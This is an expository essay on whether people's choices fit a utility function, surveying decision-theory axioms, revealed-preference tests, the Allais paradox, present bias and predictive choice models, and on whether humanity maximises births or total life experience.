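# Are humans utility maximisers, and does humanity maximise births and life experience?

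## What does it mean to say that people, or humanity, maximise something?

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists use utility functions to describe how people choose, and philosophers use them to ask how people ought to choose. In both fields, a person is a utility maximiser if one fixed utility function fits all her choices, meaning that she always picks the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

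Humanity as a whole is sometimes described more boldly, as a species that aims for as much human life and experience as possible. This description specifies what is maximised, whereas calling someone a utility maximiser does not, since she may value money, children, quiet or revenge most. Evidence that humanity does not maximise births or experience therefore does not settle whether people maximise some utility function, and the two claims need separate tests.

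### From preferences to numbers

Decision theory starts from preferences. An agent weakly prefers B to A if she finds B at least as desirable as A. If she also weakly prefers A to B, she is indifferent between them; if not, she strictly prefers B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that a utility function can represent her preferences over a finite list of options exactly when she can compare any two of them and her weak preferences are transitive, meaning that if she weakly prefers C to B and B to A, she also weakly prefers C to A. Any numbers will do, as long as she strictly prefers options with higher numbers and is indifferent between options with equal ones.

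Such numbers show only how outcomes rank, so their averages can't be used to compare gambles. Suppose one gamble offers an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Changing the top outcome's number from 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of outcomes the same but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

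To judge gambles, then, one needs to know how far apart the outcomes are in utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to work this out from choices between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. For example, someone may be indifferent between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. If we set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and since she likes $40 exactly as much, u($40) = 0.5. The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer. Her choice shows only that the utility of $40 is midway between those of $0 and $100, so utilities of 1, 3 and 5 would describe her equally well.

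The gamble pays $50 on average, so she is giving up an average of $10 to avoid the risk. In *Decision Theory*, Buchak traces the idea of utility to this kind of case. Under Blaise Pascal's original rule, gamblers should maximise average money, but most people would rather have $100 for certain than an even chance of $50 or $150, and this does not seem foolish. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the satisfaction that money brings, which grows more slowly the richer a person is.

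Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not assume that people average anything. They set four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences between lotteries:

1. Completeness: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if she weakly prefers A to B and B to C, she also weakly prefers A to C.
3. Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, some probability makes her indifferent between B for certain and a lottery over A and C.
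4. Independence: if she weakly prefers B to A, she also weakly prefers a given chance of B to the same chance of A, when both lotteries give the same thing otherwise.

Continuity sounds wrong to many people, who say that no risk of death, however small, is worth taking for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

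The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function exists whose expected value ranks every lottery as she does. The proof builds the function much as in the $40 example, assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. By continuity, each outcome in between is as good as some lottery between the best and the worst, and the chance of the best in that lottery becomes the outcome's utility. By independence, every prize in a complicated lottery can be replaced with its matching lottery, so the whole is equivalent to a single probability of getting the best outcome and otherwise the worst. That probability is the lottery's expected utility, and she prefers the lottery where it is higher.

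Her answer about $40 therefore commits her to other choices. She should take a 60 per cent chance of $100 over a certain $40, since 0.6 is more than 0.5. She should also be indifferent between a 50 per cent chance of $40 and a 25 per cent chance of $100, since both come to 0.25. If she strictly prefers one of these two gambles, she violates independence, and no utility function fits her. The theorem does not establish whether real people meet the conditions, and typical individuals do not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*.

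### Three claims in one phrase

"People maximise utility" can mean that a utility function can represent their choices, that their minds compute one, or that they ought to choose as if they had one. Different evidence is relevant to each claim.

The claim about representation is only about the pattern of people's choices, not how they make them. In the online discussion of the forum post *Against utility functions*, one commenter objected that people cannot know probabilities exactly or work out utilities in time to act. Another replied that the theorem doesn't require this, and that only an agent that checks its options against an explicit copy of its utility function would need to do so. The reply is right about representation, because someone who has never heard of expected utility can satisfy all four axioms.

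The claim that people's minds maximise utility faces a serious objection. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a critique of how AI researchers model people, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that many everyday decision problems are too complex for anyone to solve optimally, and that people seem to rely on rules of thumb instead. Theorists also disagree about whether utility is meant to be something in the head. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) reports that philosophers typically treat utilities as psychologically real, while economists treat them as only a way to represent preferences. He thinks the philosophers' reading is better for describing people. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, defends the economists' reading, even for theorists who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires. If utility only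 summarises choices, then "she chose it because it had more utility" just restates her choice. The sentence might explain her choice if utility is a real strength of desire, but we would need evidence of that desire apart from the choice itself.

Experiments on behaviour cannot refute the claim that people ought to maximise expected utility, because everyone might be choosing badly. Its defenders support it by arguing that incoherent agents risk losses. In a money pump, for example, an agent accepts each of a series of trades and ends up with less than she started with. Buchak adds that a rule to maximise expected utility would not be interesting if people were unable to break it.

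In practice, too, one of these claims can be true when another is false. A mind could compute utilities but make random errors when it compares them. Machine-learning researchers often model people in roughly this way, using what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as Boltzmann rationality. In this model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), and a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 10, the person in the $40 example would take the 60 per cent chance of $100 over the certain $40 about 73 per cent of the time. The other 27 per cent of her choices would contradict her own utility function. She is only approximately a utility maximiser, and that weaker claim is harder to refute.

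### What utility is not

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, used "utility" to mean pleasure and the absence of pain. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguished decision utility, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels. They imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They have equal decision utility for him even though their experienced utilities are very different.

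People with normal memories can go wrong in a similar way. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, participants held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The longer trial therefore contained all the pain of the shorter one and some extra. Asked which to repeat, 69 per cent of the 32 participants chose the longer trial, including 17 of the 21 whose reported pain had clearly dropped towards the end. People seem to judge such an episode by its worst moment and its last, and to give little weight to its length. The experiment shows that people can choose the option that involves more pain, but its episodes were short and passive and took place in a laboratory, so it does not show that people misjudge whole years in this way. Kahneman and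 colleagues concluded that the participants had failed to maximise experienced utility, though they may well have maximised remembered utility.

Inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. Natural selection tends to raise fitness, but Kahneman and colleagues remark that this need not produce creatures that maximise pleasure. It also need not produce creatures that want to pass on their genes. For example, a couple who reliably use contraception have a clear preference, and a utility function that represents it may rank having fewer descendants above having more.

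Another quantity humanity might maximise is the sum of wellbeing over everyone who ever lives, which total utilitarianism, a view in ethics, uses to judge which outcome is best. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities cannot be added across people to give this sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two travellers who rank Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff in the same order and accept the same gambles between them. One would love to go to Cardiff, while the other finds it the least bad of three poor options, but their choices don't reveal who would gain more from going. Multiplying one traveller's utilities by ten would not change her choices, but sending her would then add more to the total. Even if every person maximised utility perfectly, "humanity's total utility" would have no meaning without a common scale.

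### Life experience as a quantity

Maximising life experience needs such a scale. Life experience (E) is the total of what people live through. It equals the number of years each person lives (Lᵢ) times the average value of those years (vᵢ), added up over all people: E = Σ Lᵢ × vᵢ. The value can include how rich, new or pleasant the experiences are, and whoever uses the formula has to decide how to weigh these qualities.

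There is a mathematical case for adding up moments within a single life. Kahneman and colleagues proved that the total must be a sum over time of the (suitably scaled) value of each instant if three conditions hold: adding a neutral stretch changes nothing, improving a moment never lowers the total, and improving one stretch improves the whole whatever comes before or after it. Novelty seems to break the third condition, since the value of a tenth visit to the same museum depends on the other nine. Kahneman and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the appeal of a strenuous afternoon walk depends on whether one spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer, and they include the effect in the value of the later moment. A repeated experience can likewise enter the sum with a lower value. However, their proof covers pleasure and pain within one life, and adding across lives is a further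 assumption.

The parts of E can move in opposite directions. A hundred people who live 80 years each, at a value of 1 per year, produce 8,000 units. So do 160 people who live 50 years each at the same value, and so do 100 people who live 50 years each at a value of 1.6. Births can therefore fall from 160 to 100 without changing the total if lives lengthen from 50 to 80 years. Novelty can also conflict with the other parts. A mountaineer may risk a shorter life to have richer years, and parents of small children may give up travel.

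Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), in *Population and Welfare*, measured something close to this total for 101 countries. They defined a country's welfare in a given year as the number of people alive times the value of a year of life to each, which rises with consumption. To estimate that value, they started from the $7.4 million at which the US Environmental Protection Agency values a life. Dividing this by the roughly 40 years that a middle-aged American had left in 2006 gives $185,000 a year, nearly five times average consumption of $38,000. On that estimate, 1 per cent more people adds as much welfare as almost 5 per cent more consumption for everybody.

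Between 1960 and 2019, consumption per person rose sixfold in Japan and threefold in Mexico, while Japan's population grew by 30 per cent and Mexico's tripled. Judged by growth in consumption per person, Japan did well and Mexico was below average. Judged by growth in total welfare, Mexico rises from the 36th percentile of countries to the 88th and Japan falls to the 32nd. Adhami and colleagues do not claim that the total is the right measure. Their result assumes that a year of life from an extra birth is worth as much as an extra year for someone already alive. It also uses consumption as a proxy for everything that makes a year good, and does not measure novelty.

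Their measure covers one year at a time and does not specify how to add years together. Many economists give later benefits less weight by multiplying a benefit t years away by a discount factor of 1/(1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the yearly discount rate. At 3 per cent, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year of life today; at 1 per cent, it counts for a little over a third; and at zero, as in the plain sum E, it counts for just as much. Kahneman and colleagues favour zero for experienced utility, arguing that the total of an experience does not depend on the date from which someone views it. They acknowledge that most economists regard discounting as compatible with rationality. Someone who maximised life experience discounted at 3 per cent could neglect the people of the next century without inconsistency.

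### The argument about humanity

With E defined, one can put together an argument from claims that demographers, psychologists and moral philosophers have mostly discussed apart:

1. A maximiser of life experience would have more children, seek more new experience and protect later generations, wherever doing so raised the total.
2. Humanity passes up many such gains.
3. So humanity does not maximise life experience.

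This form of argument is valid, and a single clear case would be enough, because a maximiser never knowingly passes up a higher total. The difficulty is showing that the total would have been higher. Few births do not prove this, since longer or better lives might make up the difference. If births fall by half, the value of each life has to double to keep the total the same. A rise in life expectancy from 40 to 80 years can do that once, but another halving would require lives of 160 years, or years twice as good. Making up the difference becomes even harder over many generations. If each generation is half as large as the one before, all the later generations together never outnumber the first, while a population that replaces itself adds another full generation every time.

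There are other ways to resist the argument. A maximiser can only choose among the options it has, so a society short of food might have few children and still be maximising E. A maximiser also acts on its beliefs, so parents who decided against another child because they wrongly thought it would lower the total would still be maximising expected life experience. It is also far from obvious that humanity chooses at all, rather than billions of people choosing for themselves.

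Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only one utility function, E. Showing that humans do not maximise any utility function would require ruling out every function, which is a much stronger claim. Suppose a couple prefer one child to two, and two to none. Utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 fit that ranking. If the couple's choices between gambles also fit those numbers, they maximise utility perfectly, though they may score rather low on E. Now suppose another couple strictly prefer one child to two, two to none, and none to one. A utility function for them would need u(one) > u(two) > u(none) > u(one), which is impossible. Both couples might end up with one child, so we cannot use a birth rate to distinguish them.

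Even a loop like that one can be explained away if the outcomes are described finely enough. Perhaps, for this couple, having no children after turning down one child is a different outcome from having none after turning down two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses to this trick. One is to limit which differences between outcomes may count. The other is to accept that some utility function will always fit, and to use the theory only to organise what one knows about a person's beliefs and desires. On the second response, "people maximise utility" is consistent with any choice, so it predicts nothing. An experimenter who wants to test the claim has to decide beforehand what counts as the same outcome, for instance that receiving $40 is the same outcome whatever gamble was offered beside it.

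## How well do people's choices fit a utility function?

If anything can count as an outcome, a utility function can fit any behaviour. If we assign a utility of 1 to everything a person did in a day and 0 to everything she might have done instead, then she maximised utility all day. The same would be true of someone who made every decision by tossing a coin. This method can also make predictions if we take any program that predicts her next action, assign 1 to that action and 0 to all others, and choose the action with the highest utility. Defenders of the method say it lets us compare people and machines by describing both in the same format. But the program predicts the action before we assign any utilities, so the utility function adds nothing to the prediction.

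Deciding beforehand which outcomes count as the same prevents this trick, but someone who was indifferent between all outcomes would still maximise utility whatever she did. A test therefore also has to assume that she cares about something, usually that she prefers more money or goods to less.

### Testing choices against prices

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases fits a utility function that rises with the quantities bought if and only if the record satisfies the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much as the second. If the second basket was cheaper, she reveals that she likes the first strictly more, since she could have bought the second and something extra for the same money. GARP requires that if a chain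 of these comparisons leads from basket X down to basket Y, no purchase reveals that she strictly prefers Y to X.

Suppose tea costs $1 a unit and coffee $2, and someone buys 2 units of tea and 4 of coffee for $10. She could have bought 4 of tea and 2 of coffee for $8, so she strictly prefers the basket with more coffee. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 of tea and 2 of coffee, again for $10. The basket with more coffee would now have cost $8, so she strictly prefers the one with more tea. No fixed utility function can rank each basket above the other, so none fits her choices.

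Afriat also turned the test into arithmetic. For each purchase i, one looks for a utility level Uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ, roughly the value of an extra dollar at the time. For every other purchase j, these must satisfy

Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of basket j at prices i − cost of basket i at prices i).

For the tea and coffee buyer, this requires U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

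Her tastes may have changed between the two weeks. Each week's purchase would then maximise a different utility function. This possibility matters more when the record covers a longer period. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) applies the test to the monthly purchase totals of 1,055 supermarket shoppers. Across months, a violation could reflect a new baby or a new diet as easily as confused choices.

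A single violation is enough to fail GARP, so economists usually measure how badly a record fails. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index is the largest fraction of every budget that we can keep while removing all violations. If we cut the tea and coffee buyer's budgets from $10 to $8, the basket she turned down each week costs exactly $8, so neither purchase reveals a strict preference any more and her index is 0.8. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret a score below 1 to mean that the person spends more than she needs to reach the utility she is aiming for.

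Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured this index for 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between two accounts. The exchange rate between the accounts changed each round, so adding a point to one might mean giving up two in the other. At the end, the computer picked one round at random, then one of the two accounts with equal chances, and the participant received 25 euro cents for every point in it.

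The scores averaged 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent to remove a typical participant's violations. An earlier laboratory experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley produced an average of 0.954, even though it ran for 50 rounds and so gave people more chances to contradict themselves. In the Dutch sample, older participants wasted 5.1 percentage points more than younger ones, and people on low incomes wasted 3.3 points more than people on high incomes. A household also had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth if the person managing its finances was one standard deviation more consistent, after allowing for income, education and occupation. This link barely weakened when Choi and colleagues added income from earlier years, but it is a correlation, and managing money might itself teach people to choose consistently.

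A score of 0.88 means that most people's choices are fairly close to fitting some utility function. But the standard is generous. Someone who put every point into the first account in every round would score a perfect 1, because she would be maximising the points in that account. Yet both accounts were equally likely to pay out, so she would be giving up money whenever the first account was the more expensive one. To catch this kind of mistake, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with their mirror image, in which the accounts and prices were swapped, and scored the two sets together. The average fell to 0.733.

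Passing GARP does not show that someone maximises expected utility either. Many participants seem to have been especially drawn to an equal split, which guaranteed the same payment whichever account came up. A utility function over the two accounts can represent that attraction, but a smooth utility of money averaged over the two possible payments cannot. Testing expected utility itself requires choices that bear on independence, the axiom that a choice between two lotteries does not depend on what they have in common.

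### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous of these tests in 1953. In a common version, a random draw picks one of 100 tickets, and the options pay as follows.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
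| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

People choose first between A and B, then between C and D. Many take A, which makes them millionaires for certain. They then take D, reasoning that they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize.

No utility function allows both choices. Set the utility of nothing at 0. Someone who prefers A to B must have

u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.89 × u($1m), and so 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m).

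Someone who prefers D to C must have

0.10 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m).

These are opposites because A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. Without that column of the table, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D.

Allais thought that choosing A and D was reasonable, and he meant the example as an objection to expected utility as a standard for rational people. Whether ordinary people choose this way depends a good deal on the details of the experiment. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalysed data from 81 experiments and concluded that the paradox is fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters state the overall probabilities instead of describing a lottery in stages. In some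 other designs the pattern reverses, and B with C becomes the more common contradiction. This reversal doesn't support expected utility theory, since B with C also violates independence. But if the two patterns were about equally common, random mistakes could explain both.

Slips can also produce a lopsided pattern of choices, which makes a related test hard to interpret. In this test, a person first chooses between $3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. Both probabilities are then divided by four, so the second choice is between a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of $4,000. Under expected utility, she should choose the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. The common ratio effect is the tendency to choose the safer option first and the riskier one second.

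Now suppose everyone slightly prefers the $3,000 in both choices but makes mistakes as Boltzmann rationality predicts, more often when the options are closer in utility. If 73 per cent pick the $3,000 in the first choice, only 56 per cent will pick it in the second, because cutting the probabilities to a quarter also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter. If the mistakes are independent, 32 per cent of people will switch from safe to risky and 15 per cent from risky to safe. An experimenter would see a clear common ratio effect even though everyone had expected-utility preferences.

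In 2024 McGranaghan, Nielsen and their co-authors argued that random error biases paired choices towards showing a common ratio effect. They recommended asking people to value the gambles instead, and found no systematic effect when they did. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that valuations are also biased. They propose a stricter test of paired choices and prove that it is unbiased under the common models of random error. When they apply it to existing data, they still find that the common ratio effect is highly prevalent. For now, the evidence favours a real effect, though simple counts of who switched will have exaggerated it.

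The common ratio effect was one of the patterns that led the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to propose prospect theory in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give losses more weight than gains, and treat small probabilities as larger than they are. In 2020 an international team put 17 of the 20 original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original results recurred for 94 per cent of the questions, usually in a weaker form, and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions where the1979 results had counted against expected utility. The exception concerned the claim that people who avoid risk when choosing between gains seek it when choosing between losses.

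Expected utility could account for about 44 per cent of the answers in those comparisons, and prospect theory for 91 per cent. This gap somewhat overstates prospect theory's advantage, because prospect theory permits every pattern that expected utility permits and more. Kahneman and Tversky had also chosen the questions to expose failures of expected utility, so the 44 per cent figure does not estimate how often it fits everyday decisions. Still, the failures were spread across respondents rather than confined to a few. The most common number of comparisons on which a person departed from expected utility in the direction of prospect theory was five.

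### Do preferences go round in circles?

Someone can violate independence and still rank all her options from best to worst. Violations of transitivity are more serious, because they rule out a utility function of any kind, including one that ignores probabilities. Experimenters have reported such violations since the 1950s. But people often answer the same question differently on different days, and a changing ranking can look like a circular one.

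An experimenter who looked only at a person's most frequent choices could call her intransitive even if her preferences were never circular. Suppose her ranking of A, B and C varies with her mood. A third of the time it is A, B, C; a third of the time B, C, A; and a third of the time C, A, B. Over many trials, she picks A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. Majority votes in a group can be circular in the same way, even when no voter's ranking is.

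Changing moods cannot explain every pattern of choices. Any strict ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the frequencies of these three choices cannot add up to more than 2, however a person's rankings vary. Frequencies of two-thirds each just meet this limit, while frequencies of 75 per cent each would exceed it. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, used conditions of this kind to re-examine earlier data and test new participants, and found that transitive but variable preferences could explain nearly all of the choices.

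Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times as well as choices and reached a different conclusion. People tend to choose quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when they are close to indifferent, so response times help to separate preference from noise. In two datasets, a sizeable share of the violations seemed to reflect circular preferences rather than noise.

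Both findings can be true, since most people's choices could be transitive on most sets of options while some of the remaining violations are real. But even the more favourable result only partly supports the idea that people maximise utility, because a person whose ranking changes with her mood has a utility function that changes over time.

### Changing one's mind as the date arrives

Some preferences reverse predictably as time passes. Suppose someone would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Economists call this present bias, and they often model it by multiplying the value of everything later than today by an extra factor β, which is less than 1. With β = 0.9 and no other discounting, the $110 tomorrow is worth $99 to her, so she takes the $100. When both sums are a month away, they are worth $99 and $90, so she plans to wait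 for the $110. But on day 30 the $100 is available immediately, so she takes it instead.

Discounting at a constant rate never causes this reversal, because it shrinks both sums by the same proportion as they move into the future, which keeps their order the same. On any single day, the present-biased person's choices fit a utility function over dated payments. No single function fits both the plan and the later choice, unless we count $100 received on day 30 as a different outcome depending on the day from which she considers it. The emptiness objection would then apply again.

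The evidence depends on what people are choosing. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) found very little present bias in choices about when to receive money, and considerably more in choices about when to do tedious work. People can borrow or save, so they may spend money before or after they receive it, whereas tedious work is unpleasant while they are doing it. Participants who put off more work were also more inclined to accept an arrangement that held them to their earlier plan, which suggests that some of them foresaw changing their minds and wanted to avoid it.

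### Preferences or mistakes?

If the deviations are mistakes, people might still have a utility function but be bad at acting on it. Leonard Savage, who developed one of the main theories of expected utility, saw his own response to Allais's problem this way. He first made the contradictory choices, then changed one of them and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, looked for such errors by taking the risk out of lotteries. Participants saw 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the version Oprea calls a mirror, they would receive the total in all the boxes divided by 100, here a certain $22.50. A mirror involves no risk, so anyone who values this one at anything but $22.50 has made a mistake.

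With lotteries, people typically overvalue small chances of a gain and undervalue large ones, and do the opposite with losses. Oprea found the same pattern, at about the same strength, with mirrors. The participants who showed it most with mirrors also showed it most with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour that prospect theory describes comes from the difficulty of working out what a complicated option is worth, and has little to do with how people feel about risk.

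Critics suspected that many participants had not understood the task. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) found that 75 per cent got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the other 25 per cent, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21 per cent of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier experiments. One such answer was to value a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance of it. Careless answers can also match prospect theory's predictions, because a person who picks a number near the middle of the scale will overvalue an option worth $2.50 and undervalue one worth $22.50.

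Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to teach participants the rules, and that errors fell sharply as participants worked through them. Among participants who made no errors on the questions, the average valuation of mirrors still departed from the correct value in the direction of prospect theory, though the median did not. In this group, errors in valuing mirrors also still predicted behaviour with lotteries. The average and median differ because about half of these participants valued a typical mirror correctly, while most of the others erred in the same direction.

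A larger experiment, *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), gives better grounds for choosing between the two sides. It compared risky tasks with similar riskless ones, across more than 74,000 decisions by more than 4,000 people. To deal with confusion, the researchers either stressed in the instructions that a task involved no risk or kept only the tasks that a participant had understood. Either way, the common ratio effect and the reluctance to take small favourable gambles stayed strong in the risky tasks and became much weaker in the riskless ones. This counts against the idea that complexity explains most of what people do with risk. It does not rule out error, however, because many people who had understood a riskless task still chose badly in it.

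Bernheim and colleagues also examined another way of spotting mistakes: asking people how confident they are in a choice. Other economists had used low confidence as part of their argument that present bias over money is a mistake. But people in the experiment often reported low confidence because a gamble might turn out badly or because they liked both options about equally, and neither reason is a sign that they chose wrongly. This weakens the argument, although the experiment tested choices about risk rather than delay.

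Complexity may matter even if it does not explain everything. Economists who analysed a million decisions across 11,000 choice problems found that the complexity of the options accounted for more of the estimated error than how close the options were in value. Boltzmann rationality, in which only closeness matters, leaves this out. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) instead treats complexity as something people dislike. In its model, the value of a lottery p is

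V(p) = expected utility of p − λ × C(p),

where C(p) measures how complex the lottery is and a positive λ means that the person prefers simpler ones. Someone who fits this formula still ranks every lottery consistently. She may violate independence, though: if she likes two lotteries equally, she can dislike a random mixture of them, because the mixture is more complicated.

Savage's change of mind suggests a more direct method: show people their inconsistencies and see what they do. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 participants, most of them undergraduates. They first offered each participant rules that would make choices on her behalf. The transitivity rule, for instance, would automatically choose A over C for someone who chose A over B and B over C. About 85 per cent of participants accepted each of the standard axioms. Only about 10 per cent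 accepted rules that reversed them, so people were not simply accepting every rule they were offered.

The participants then chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked because they tend to provoke violations. Of those who had accepted transitivity, 43 per cent made choices that violated it. For independence, the figure was 75 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict and let them change anything they liked. Participants revised their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47 per cent of cases, gave up the axiom in 13 per cent, and left the conflict as it was in 37 per cent.

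The results behind these averages differ widely between axioms. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) re-analysed the data one axiom at a time to test whether people revised their choices more readily to fit a standard axiom than to fit its reversed version. People did so for transitivity and for the rule that a choice between two options should not depend on a third. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for this second rule, with smaller effects. Bayle and colleagues found no such tendency for independence. They note that this agrees with experiments in which people kept their Allais choices even after reading Savage's arguments against them.

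When people violate independence and refuse to revise their choices, that is only weak evidence of a settled preference. Bayle and colleagues found that participants did not tend to revise their choices to fit stochastic dominance either. This rule says that one should take a lottery that offers a better chance of every higher prize. Of the participants who had accepted it, 85 per cent broke it, and hardly anyone can have wanted a plainly worse lottery. Some people evidently fail to see a conflict even when it is on the screen. A voluntary revision, by contrast, is fairly good evidence that the original choice was a mistake.

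Treating deviations as mistakes also means that people's choices no longer settle what they are trying to maximise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an extreme case in which someone who tries to satisfy her preferences behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite preferences and systematically frustrates them. Even favouring simpler explanations does not reliably separate such cases. A theorist who can add any error can make any utility function fit the choices, so the theory of errors needs restrictions as much as the theory of preferences does.

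### Which models predict best?

One way to test both theories is to see how well they predict choices that nobody used to build them. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles, far more than earlier experiments. They then used neural networks to search for the best version of each kind of theory. In one version of expected utility, the network could use any utility curve for money that improved the predictions, so a badly chosen formula could not explain a failure. In the most accurate models, the way people treated a gamble's prizes and probabilities could depend on the other gamble on offer. A fixed utility function rules this out, because it gives each gamble a value that doesn't depend on the alternative.

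In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used a single model instead of a separate formula for each task. They took an existing language model and trained it further on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people left out of the training better than existing psychological models did. Its success shows that human choices contain regularities that the older models miss. But it does not identify those regularities, and a researcher who wants to know why someone turned down a gamble may still learn more from a formula with three parameters.

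Simple formulas can predict people's choices very well in narrow tasks. In *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022) compared a theory's errors with those of a crude baseline and of the best prediction that machine learning could make from the same information. A theory's completeness is the share of the gap in error between the baseline and the best prediction that it closes. Prospect theory was about 95 per cent complete in predicting the sums of money that people consider equal in value to simple lotteries. A more elaborate model could therefore improve on it only slightly in that task, but the lotteries were simple and the measure covers only what can be predicted from a lottery's description.

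None of these models describes how a decision unfolds, which was a large part of the complaint in Sotala's forum post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* (2010). Sotala accepts that one could in principle construct an enormously complicated utility function for a person, but argues that it would be a misleading way to think about her. In Sotala's view, utility functions suit machines that we want to be predictable and to have stable preferences, and people are not like that. Drawing on the philosopher Tim van Gelder, Sotala adds that utility theory leaves out where utilities come from, why they change, and why people hesitate.

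As an alternative, Sotala describes decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. It begins with ordinary expected utility and relaxes one assumption at a time. Suppose option A yields 200 units of utility if one event happens and −200 if another does, while option B yields −500 and +500. If the first event has a probability of 0.6, A has an expected utility of 40 and B of −100, and a utility maximiser always takes A. The theory then changes this picture in six steps:

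1. Attention fluctuates. At some moments the person thinks mostly about the second event, and whenever it gets more than half of her attention, B looks better.
2. She takes many such momentary impressions and adds them up, and she decides when the total in favour of one option reaches a threshold. The threshold is high for important decisions, which therefore take longer and go wrong less often.
3. The total need not start at zero. Past experience can give one option a head start, which matters most when she is in a hurry.
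4. Early and late impressions can count for different amounts.
5. Consequences get more attention as she comes closer to committing herself, and the increase is steeper for bad consequences than for good ones.
6. Each impression takes time, so the model predicts how many seconds a decision will last.

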